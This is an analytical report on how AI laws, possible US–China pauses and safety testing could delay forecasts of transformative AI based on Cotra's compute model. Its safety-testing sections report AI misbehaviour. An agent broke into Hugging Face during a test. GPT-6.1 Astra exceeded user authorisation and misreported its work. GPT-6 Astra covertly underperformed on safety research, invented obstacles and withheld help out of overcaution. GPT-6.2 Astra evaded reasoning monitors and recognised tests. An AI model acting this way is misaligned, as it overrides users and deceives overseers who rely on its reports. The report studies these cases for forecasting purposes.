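American state laws on advanced AI mostly require disclosure. They followed SB 1047, a controversial California bill that would have made developers more liable for harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills shifted towards transparency, with developers publishing how they assess and limit risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

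Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws limits training compute or requires a developer to wait for permission. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. These laws directly cause almost no delay, though audits could lead a company to postpone a release.

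The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation and temporary restrictions. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, 2026). The administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them by early July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This shows that a government can restrict a particular model quickly, but the controls were too brief to affect a forecast.

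Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None has become law. The table also includes two other measures and gives an estimate of how long each measure would delay the compute route if it became law and the government used it.

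| Proposal | What it would do | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Close to zero unless the government blocks a model |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency review for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | One or two months |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Months, or longer if the regulator refuses |
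| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government tests before internal or public use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Months to several years |
| Superintelligence ban planned by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Permanent ban on developing or deploying it | Lasting within the United States |

If the government reviewed every model for two months before release, the whole sequence of models would run only two months late, because developers can train the next model during the review. This would lower Cotra's probability of transformative AI by about 0.2 percentage points for 2036 and 0.4 for 2050. The delays could accumulate if developers also had to wait before using a model in their own research, as the SAFE AI Act would require, because each model helps to build its successor.

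The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of progress. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to accept limits on the growth of capabilities or of inputs such as compute. If the limits halved the yearly growth in affordable compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 2028, the medium-horizon run would become affordable in about 2053 instead of 2044 on Cotra's central trends. If they also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the date would be about 2060. Both delayed dates depend on other countries keeping to the same limits.

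Timing limits what these bills could do in the next few years. Even if the president signed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until mid-2028, 18 months later, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. California could move sooner, but so far it has only recommendations. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom's advisers have recommended powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

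The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but it may not cover a similar incident. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing.

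### A negotiated slowdown

The United States and China have discussed AI but have not agreed to slow it. After the two presidents met in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account of the meeting emphasised human control. Axios reported in September that the two governments would set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. None of this restricts training or compute, so it does not directly change a forecast, although a working channel could make a later agreement easier.

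The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, actions by the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so its ten-year delay is not evidence that a slowdown will happen.

The plan might delay TAI less than superintelligence. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project estimates that world GDP would still grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe limits on AI and robots. That is about 70% a year, more than double the roughly 32% that Cotra's definition of TAI requires. In this scenario, TAI arrives years before superintelligence, so a forecaster who shifted a TAI forecast by ten years to allow for the plan would overstate its effect.

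The plan also needs both governments to want it. Astral Codex Ten estimates a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States sought one. China is behind, so it would gain from a delay, and its leaders have expressed concern about AI risks. But China has a reputation as a difficult negotiating partner, and according to the post, the Trump administration would probably mishandle the talks even if it wanted them. If there were a one-in-three chance that Washington would try, the overall chance of such a pause would be 5%. A frightening accident could raise both numbers.

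The effect of a pause would also depend on whether chip production continued. If governments banned large training runs from 2030 to 2040 but factories kept producing chips, developers could start the postponed runs as soon as the ban ended. TAI that would have arrived in 2035 would come soon after 2040, but TAI due in 2045 would hardly be delayed. The forecast probability of TAI by 2050 would barely fall, whereas it would fall by 23 points if progress resumed where it had stopped. However, a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause could be dangerous, which would give governments a reason to extend the pause.

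### Could a ban last?

Some moratoriums end quickly, while others lead to lasting restrictions. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon resumed it. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground, and many countries' bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. Germany shut down some of its nuclear reactors in 2011 for a planned three months, but the closures became part of a complete phase-out. Regulation can also slow a technology without banning it. Nuclear capacity in the United States has been almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

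A safety rule for AI could work in the same way if it required developers to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions, since nobody knows how to prove that. One writer in 2023 estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. That estimate includes many restrictions that would eventually end, so the chance of a ban lasting until 2100 must be lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 10% chance that regulation prevents transformative AGI by 2100.

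Enforcement would become harder as computing gets cheaper. On Cotra's central price trend, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $250 million in 2025 and would cost about $250,000 in 2050. Governments can watch a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but not everyone who can spend $250,000. Strict limits on chip production would slow the fall in prices, but every country with advanced chip factories would have to accept them for decades. Bans on human cloning have not had this problem, because cloning people offers no comparable profit.

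A lasting worldwide ban is therefore unlikely, with perhaps a 5% chance. Rough guesses for the other outcomes are a 40% chance of a three-year delay, a 15% chance of a ten-year delay, and a 40% chance of almost no effect. Under these guesses, the compute-only forecast is too high by about 4 percentage points for 2036, 9 for 2050 and 5 for 2100. The near-term overestimate could be smaller, because a very fast arrival would leave little time to pass and apply a law. The delay from regulation would also partly overlap with the delay from building graders and training environments, since developers could keep building them during a pause.

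Leaving out temporary rules biases the forecast most around mid-century. By 2100, about 4 of the 5 points come from the small chance of a permanent ban. In the earlier worked example, a 5% chance of such a ban would halve the model's underestimate for 2100.

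## Safety testing and reliability work

Laws that require safety tests would mostly add to work that developers already do. After the final training run, a developer has to find out what the model can do, correct its worst behaviour and convince people that they can rely on it. A compute-only forecast includes no time for this work.

### From a trained model to a trusted one

Developers first test the model's abilities, including dangerous ones such as hacking, and check its *alignment*, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what they intend. They try to fix the failures, usually with more training, and then test again because a fix can cause new problems. They also add safeguards, such as monitors that review the model's actions and filters that block risky requests. They usually release the model in stages, first to a few employees, then to selected customers and then to the public,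 so that a failure the tests missed does less harm.

These steps often repeat. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture. While some employees had access to it, the model began to misbehave in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When it reran a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

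Cotra's model allows for some of the cost of this work. Her ceiling on spending assumes that a whole project costs about five times as much as its final training run, which leaves money for experiments and staff. Safeguards also use compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If safeguards made an entire training run 20% more expensive, the run would become affordable only two or three months later on Cotra's central trends, so omitting the time this work takes matters more than omitting its cost.

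### Whether a transformative system has to be reliable

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Cotra's draft for a newsletter in 2020, thought it allowed too little for safety and reliability work. To make money from deploying a model, a developer has to ensure that it is aligned, robust and reliable. Shah expected this to become easier as research advanced and models became more capable, but thought a public backlash might delay deployment. If this had been his only disagreement, he would have moved Cotra's median for TAI from 2050 to 2055 or 2060. Her affordability curve is at about 52% in 2055 and 55% in 2060, so on Shah's view it is about 2 percentage points too high in 2055 or 5 points too high in 2060.

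One reader replied that an unaligned system could still be profitable if its developer had a training signal that tracks economic value, such as a trading firm's net income or the time people spend on a social network. The damage from a mistake would also have to be limited, which a trading firm can arrange by letting the AI control only part of its fund. Shah answered that he was talking about transformative systems, whose mistakes would almost certainly not do limited damage, and that he didn't see how a trading system could have an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. The reader said that if a trading company led the world in AI, research that ignored safety might not look unprofitable until a catastrophe happened.

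Shah is probably right about trading. A tenfold increase in economic growth requires AI to do nearly all kinds of work, including medicine and construction, where a single mistake can do great damage. But research on AI itself fits the reader's two conditions much better. A developer can measure whether an experiment improved a model, and most failed experiments waste only some compute. An AI company could therefore use an unreliable system to speed up its own research long before a hospital would trust it. Failures in AI research can still do more damage than expected, as in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

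METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much extra progress reliability requires. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could complete tasks of about an hour with 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates, in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% reliability, and the time horizon at 80% is a quarter as long as at 50%, so the odds are roughly inversely proportional to task length. At 99% reliability the odds are 99 to 1, so by the same relationship the time horizon is about 1/99 as long as at 50%.

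| Reliability required | Horizon compared with 50% | Wait if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times shorter | 14 months |
| 95% | 19 times shorter | 2.5 years |
| 99% | 99 times shorter | 3.9 years |

If horizons doubled every four months, close to the pace of 2024 and 2025, the wait for 99% would be a little over two years. These figures extrapolate METR's curve well beyond the success rates it can measure accurately, and they are based on one model. They also overstate the delay for work that people can check. Companies already manage human professionals' mistakes with reviews, tests and insurance. If a second system catches nine out of ten errors, a model that succeeds 90% of the time is good enough for a job that requires 99%.

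Cotra's estimate may already include some of this delay, because she asks for a model that can do a remote worker's job about as well as a person can. A forecaster who takes that requirement to include a worker's reliability would double-count the delay by adding it separately.

### How long testing has held models back

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It had at first judged the model too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*). General users therefore waited about two months for most of the model's abilities, and still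 did not have the hacking ability that led to the restriction.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar but shorter delay. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the highest risk level for hacking in its safety framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI wanted to make Astra generally available but needed to do more safety work first (Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026)). OpenAI released the model in early September.

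OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but never did. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model gave up on hard tasks less often than its predecessor, but it went beyond what users had authorised and didn't report its work clearly enough (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 21 November.

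Earlier release delays lasted longer. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it postponed its open-weight model to run more safety tests, according to *Techcrunch*, Liberal.gr's Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Altman noted that a developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them.

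| Case | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged release of larger and larger versions | 9 months |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Testing and further training after the main run | 7 months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Extra tests of high-risk areas | About 3 weeks after the planned date |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted access, then general release of a similar model with safeguards | About 2 months |
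| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Stronger security and monitoring before release | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancelled, with a successor soon afterwards | Under 2 months |

These delays are small compared with the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast. The dates at which her curve reaches 10% and 50% are 21 years apart, and the most aggressive and most conservative medians she found plausible are at least 40 years apart. Even a nine-month delay would take less than 1 percentage point off her probability of TAI by 2036 and less than 2 points off her probability of TAI by 2050. A delay matters more for a forecaster who expects TAI soon. If their probability is rising by 10 points a year, a nine-month delay lowers it by 7 or 8 points.

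The cases are also a biased sample. They cover models that companies chose to discuss, and competition gives companies a strong reason to keep delays short. None of the models was transformative. A company might test a transformative model for much longer, or for less time if a rival were about to release one.

#### Pauses in training

A pause in training, unlike a postponed release, can delay every later model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. In September it paused training again for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems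 appeared (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026)).

The two pauses add up to 25 days in one three-month period. If every quarter were like that and OpenAI never made up the lost time, it would lose about 2.7 years per decade. But TAI arrives when the first developer builds it, so a pause at one company delays TAI only until a rival catches up.

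OpenAI also kept most of its chips busy. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI's role in OpenAI's own research, gives figures for the week after OpenAI placed extra restrictions on Astra. Reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. Progress may have slowed by more than 2%, because the research that continued on weaker models was probably less valuable, though some of it will help later models.

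### When safety work sets the pace

Delays would be much longer if safety research fell steadily behind capabilities. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project raised this possibility in 2026 when he forecast the arrival of the *automated coder*, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would be the bottleneck. An AI that misjudges evidence or misreports its work is less useful to engineers, even if it codes well.

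Halstead's forecast extrapolates the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, which already reflects the drag from these weaknesses. The extrapolation would be misleading if technical skill and trustworthiness were hard to substitute for each other and trustworthiness improved more slowly. Better technical skill would bring large gains at first, but engineers would eventually spend most of their time checking the AI's work, and further gains in skill would add little.

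In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's November report, the company tested for the problem with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

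OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. When it removed every attempt in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 points to 0.75. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi notes that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Excessive caution is therefore the simplest explanation, since safety research often involves asking a model to do suspicious things, such as evading a monitor.

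The 10-to-16 ratio probably doesn't apply to all research. If it did, AI would speed up safety work much less than capabilities work, and safety would fall further behind with each generation of models. In employees' ordinary use, Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks, compared with 0.11% of capabilities tasks. That count misses cases in which the model never wrote the decision down, which OpenAI found were the majority in the sessions that first raised concern. The problem may be fixable, because the gap disappeared when OpenAI reversed the parameter changes from one training dataset.

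The discovery did not delay Astra's release. Staff first noticed the problem on 20 August, and two or three weeks later OpenAI introduced the model in *GPT-6 Astra* as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Companies release models with known faults, so an unsolved safety problem does not necessarily delay a release.

Testing may take longer as models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Developers learn less from a test the model recognises, so they need harder tests or more evidence from real use. But OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which could speed up both safeguards and capabilities.

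OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He was arguing for legislation that would bind OpenAI's competitors too, and a company's stated priorities are weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were ahead.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

Some safety research has sped up progress in AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research into training AI towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, whose success helped attract the money for today's training runs.

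A hundredfold gain in effective compute would equal about five years of progress on Cotra's trends. The actual gain was much smaller, because raters mostly rewarded the small model for following instructions, and feedback training can't give a model knowledge it never learned. But feedback training turned hard-to-use models into products. This counts against Shah's delay, since some of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it more valuable.

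The same thing happened with OpenAI's long-running model. It often failed to retain instructions during long sessions, and training it to retain them also kept it aligned for longer. Customers would pay for that improvement even if they had no concern about safety.

Safeguards can also make a release possible. Without a way to block dangerous requests, Anthropic might have kept its Mythos-class models restricted for longer. Lehane argues more generally that people and governments will not adopt AI they don't trust, though he has an interest in presenting OpenAI's safeguards as good for business.

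Concern about safety can be a reason to train larger models sooner. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need to build defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). If several leading developers reasoned this way, safety concerns would speed up the training runs that a compute-based forecast counts.

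### Inside a company, at release or in the economy

The delay from safety testing and reliability work depends on how TAI is defined. A transformative model could exist for some time before it brought the economic growth that Cotra's definition requires.

Companies apply different safety standards to internal development and to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wants internal development to be safe too but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). A definition of arrival based on release would exclude GPT-6.1 Astra, which could do difficult work but was never released.

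The table gives rough guesses for the delay under each definition and the number of points it would take off Cotra's curve.

| What counts as arrival | Work that has to finish first | Delay | 2036 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists inside a company | Securing the training run, occasional pauses | Up to 6 months | Under 1 | 1 | Under 1 |
| The company releases it | Evaluation, fixes, safeguards | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 1 |
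| The economy grows much faster | Reliability high enough for most important work | 4 years | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The one-year figure is slightly longer than any recorded release delay, to allow for more careful testing of a transformative model. The four-year figure comes from the 99% reliability calculation and is the least certain. It would be shorter if AI systems inside a company sped up the research that makes them reliable, which they could begin to do before release.

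The delays in the last row also overlap with those from other causes. A developer can improve a model's reliability while regulators decide whether to allow its use, and many of the graders and training environments used to train a model for a job also help make it reliable. Adding four years to the delays estimated for feedback and regulation would therefore count some of the same time twice.

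## How forecasters correct for what their models omit

Delays from different causes overlap, so forecasters cannot correct a compute-based forecast by estimating each delay and adding them up. Instead, they adjust the model's output by judgement, build the missing factor into the model, or publish a conditional forecast and leave readers to allow for the events it excludes. All three methods produce a date or a probability, so readers can easily mistake their results for estimates of the same thing.

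### Adjusting the output by judgement

Cotra adjusted her forecast very little for what her model omits, and she told Filan that the uncertainty outside the model was probably smaller than the 22 orders of magnitude within it. On her central trends, affordable effective compute grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so 22 orders of magnitude take about 55 years. The uncertainty outside the model could be much smaller and still justify moving the median by a decade.

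The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made larger corrections in 2022. He first changed inputs to Cotra's model that he thought were wrong. For example, he assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, where Cotra had 2 to 3.5 years. He also assumed that a transformative model needs about a third of the human brain's computation, where she had ten times as much. These and other changes moved the median forecast from 2052 to 2036. He then gave a personal forecast that also allowed for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown problems.

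| | Adapted model | Personal view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | about 2025 | about 2028 |
| Median | about 2036 | about 2041 |
| 75th percentile | about 2052 | about 2058 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| Model's computation compared with the brain's | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on the short-horizon anchor | 24% | 30% |
| Weight on the medium-horizon anchor | 35% | 31% |
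| Weight on the long-horizon anchor | 17% | 13% |

The personal view is three to six years later, but the inputs also changed, so the gap doesn't measure how much wars and pandemics matter. Hobbhahn explained that he had changed the anchor weights to allow for considerations outside the model, and that readers should mostly ignore the weights and look at the final distribution. The changes also partly cancel, because on his trends doubling the size of the model delays the affordability date by roughly a year, while more weight on short horizons brings it forward. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the five-year difference at the median comes from war, from pandemics, or from a different opinion about the brain.

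The two columns may also give dates for different events. The adapted model gives the year when enough compute is available. Hobbhahn thought it could take up to four more years to engineer and train the AI system and for it to have a transformative economic impact. If his personal view includes that lag, the lag could explain most of the five-year gap, leaving little to attribute to disasters. He named no correction for other routes to TAI, although 2058 is late enough for them to matter.

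By December 2023, Hobbhahn's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, was 2030 or earlier. He was by then unsure about TAI because he had conflicting beliefs about how AI would affect the economy. His AGI median is at least 11 years earlier than his 2041 median for TAI. Part of that difference comes from the change of milestone, but it is still more than twice the size of his correction for omitted factors. Correcting for omissions such as wars helps little if errors in the inputs make the forecast wrong by a decade.

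### The forecasting tournament of 2022

One way to measure how much omitted factors matter is to ask the same people for both the inputs to a compute-based model and their own probability of TAI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments.

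In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar entered superforecasters' median answers to three questions into Cotra's model. About 30 superforecasters had answered each question. They were not asked how much compute a transformative model would need, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for that.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
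| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs, the probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%. The probability rises to about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Slower growth in spending makes the most difference. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question covered only image recognition up to 2030.

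After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about long-run AI. The median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance and AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The model's 35% is 31 points above the first figure and 22 above the second. If either gap measured the effect of omitted factors, compute-only forecasts would be nearly useless for 2070.

#### Different definitions

The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. This is a lower bar than Cotra's 32%, but the growth has to have happened by 2070, whereas her model estimates only when somebody could pay to train a system capable of causing it. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Since the superforecasters thought AGI much likelier than 15% growth, they apparently doubted, for reasons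 of economics rather than compute supply, that even AI able to replace human workers would speed up the economy that much by 2070.

The tournament had instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the answers, and comparing them with the model leads to a very different conclusion.

| Superforecasters | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
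|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with their inputs | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | – | 75% |
| AGI, in the later survey | – | – | 13% | – |
| Growth above 15% in some year, in the later survey | – | – | 3.75% | 3% |

Measured against the Bostrom question, the model is 2 points too high for 2030, about right for 2050 and 15 points too low for 2100, which is the pattern Cotra predicted. Measured against the growth question, it is 57 points too high for 2100, so even the sign of the bias depends on which question is used.

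The survey answers are also inconsistent with each other. The median chance of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the chance by the later date cannot be lower. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and participants answered it alone, so they probably gave it less careful thought than the tournament questions.

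#### Disbelief in the model

Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably not accept the assumptions of Cotra's model, especially her distribution for the compute requirement. Some teams argued that deep learning was a dead end, or that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Forecasters who believe this think C(Y) itself is too high, so the gap has two parts:

gap = (the model's C − the forecaster's own C) + (the forecaster's own C − F)

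Only the difference between a forecaster's own C and F is bias from omitted factors. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Cotra's framework is right, and that no affordable training run would work if it is wrong. That forecaster's own C for 2070 is about 12%. With F at 3.75%, omitted factors account for about 8 points of the 31-point gap between Cotra's C and F, and doubt about the framework accounts for the other 23. The tournament did not collect forecasters' own values of C, so nobody can calculate the real split.

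Some omitted factors had already affected the inputs. Teams said compute might stay expensive because of a war over Taiwan, a global economic decline or a catastrophe. They also argued that a shortage of text would keep language models smaller and training runs cheaper. The 35% therefore already includes some allowance for war and data shortages, so subtracting more for them would count them twice.

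The superforecasters' direct answers are not a reliable benchmark for F either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters also put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI did so in July 2025. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so this record does not show whose probabilities for 2070 are best.

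### Judgement and conditions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project adjusts its model by judgement and publishes its forecasts as conditional. Its mid-2026 update forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, meaning AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. The model can estimate this date from how much AI speeds up programmers, from AI companies' revenue or from time horizons. All three methods give similar dates, and each forecaster then decides how far to trust the result.

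| Forecaster | Change to the model's forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | One month earlier and slightly more confident | The three methods agree, and events are moving at about 75% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* |
| Eli Lifland | Later | Unknown errors in the model, and data bottlenecks |
| Brendan Halstead | 70% by January 2030 becomes 60%, and nearly 90% by January 2035 becomes 80% | The model seems too confident |

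Lifland has some evidence that adjusting for unknown problems helps. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for the *superhuman coder*, a somewhat more demanding milestone, and he set his own median at 2030 to allow for such problems. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He is making a smaller adjustment this time because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. One apparent success is weak support for a general rule, though, especially since the milestone has not yet arrived.

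His second reason is that the model treats data only implicitly. AI Futures assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so a data shortage can't slow progress by itself. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast a bit later, at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data. He did not say how much of his adjustment is for data and how much is for unknown errors.

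Halstead cut the probability by about 10 points at both dates after weighing considerations in each direction. Early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, and he now expects more spending on AI than the model's inputs imply. These point to an earlier date, while unknown problems and the chance that epistemics and alignment become the bottleneck point to a later one.

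Those two cuts seem to work like a one-in-eight chance that the model is wrong and no automated coder arrives by 2035, which is closer to a lasting halt than to a delay. Multiplying both of the model's probabilities by 0.87 gives 61% and 78%, close to his figures. A delay would take many more points off the 2030 figure than off the 2035 one, because the model's curve climbs steeply before 2030 and then averages only about 4 points a year over the next five years.

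For the next stage, from the automated coder to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Halstead adjusted for his doubts within the simulation. In a quarter of the simulated runs, he made this stage last at least six months, in case some research steps have to happen one after another. Because the model ignores that AI may speed up chip research and production, he also gave the stage a maximum length in each run, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. These numbers are guesses as well, but another forecaster can change the quarter to a half and see how the forecast changes.

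#### What the condition leaves to the reader

The same update states that all the group's forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed no such slowdowns. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its readers could not clearly tell whether that date allowed for regulation.

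The group argues that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to include the likelihood of every possible slowdown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND whose text language models mainly drafted under human direction, gives a practical reason to agree. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The report recommends forecasts that compare timelines under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what would happen without a slowdown, and can't learn that from a forecast that already includes the legislator's probable vote.

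Most other readers want to know what will happen, so they have to remove the condition themselves. If s is the probability of a slowdown, p is the forecast without one, and q is the probability of arrival by the same date with one, then:

F = (1 − s) × p + s × q

Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If that is treated as the forecast without a slowdown, and a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would halve the probability of arrival by that date to 30%, the corrected forecast is 52.5%. This assumes that a slowdown is as likely when AI is progressing slowly as when it is progressing fast, but governments are more likely to act if an automated coder looks close. If every slowdown happened in the 60% of cases in which the automated coder would have arrived by January 2030, and half of the slowdowns pushed it past that date, the forecast would fall by 12.5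 points to 47.5%.

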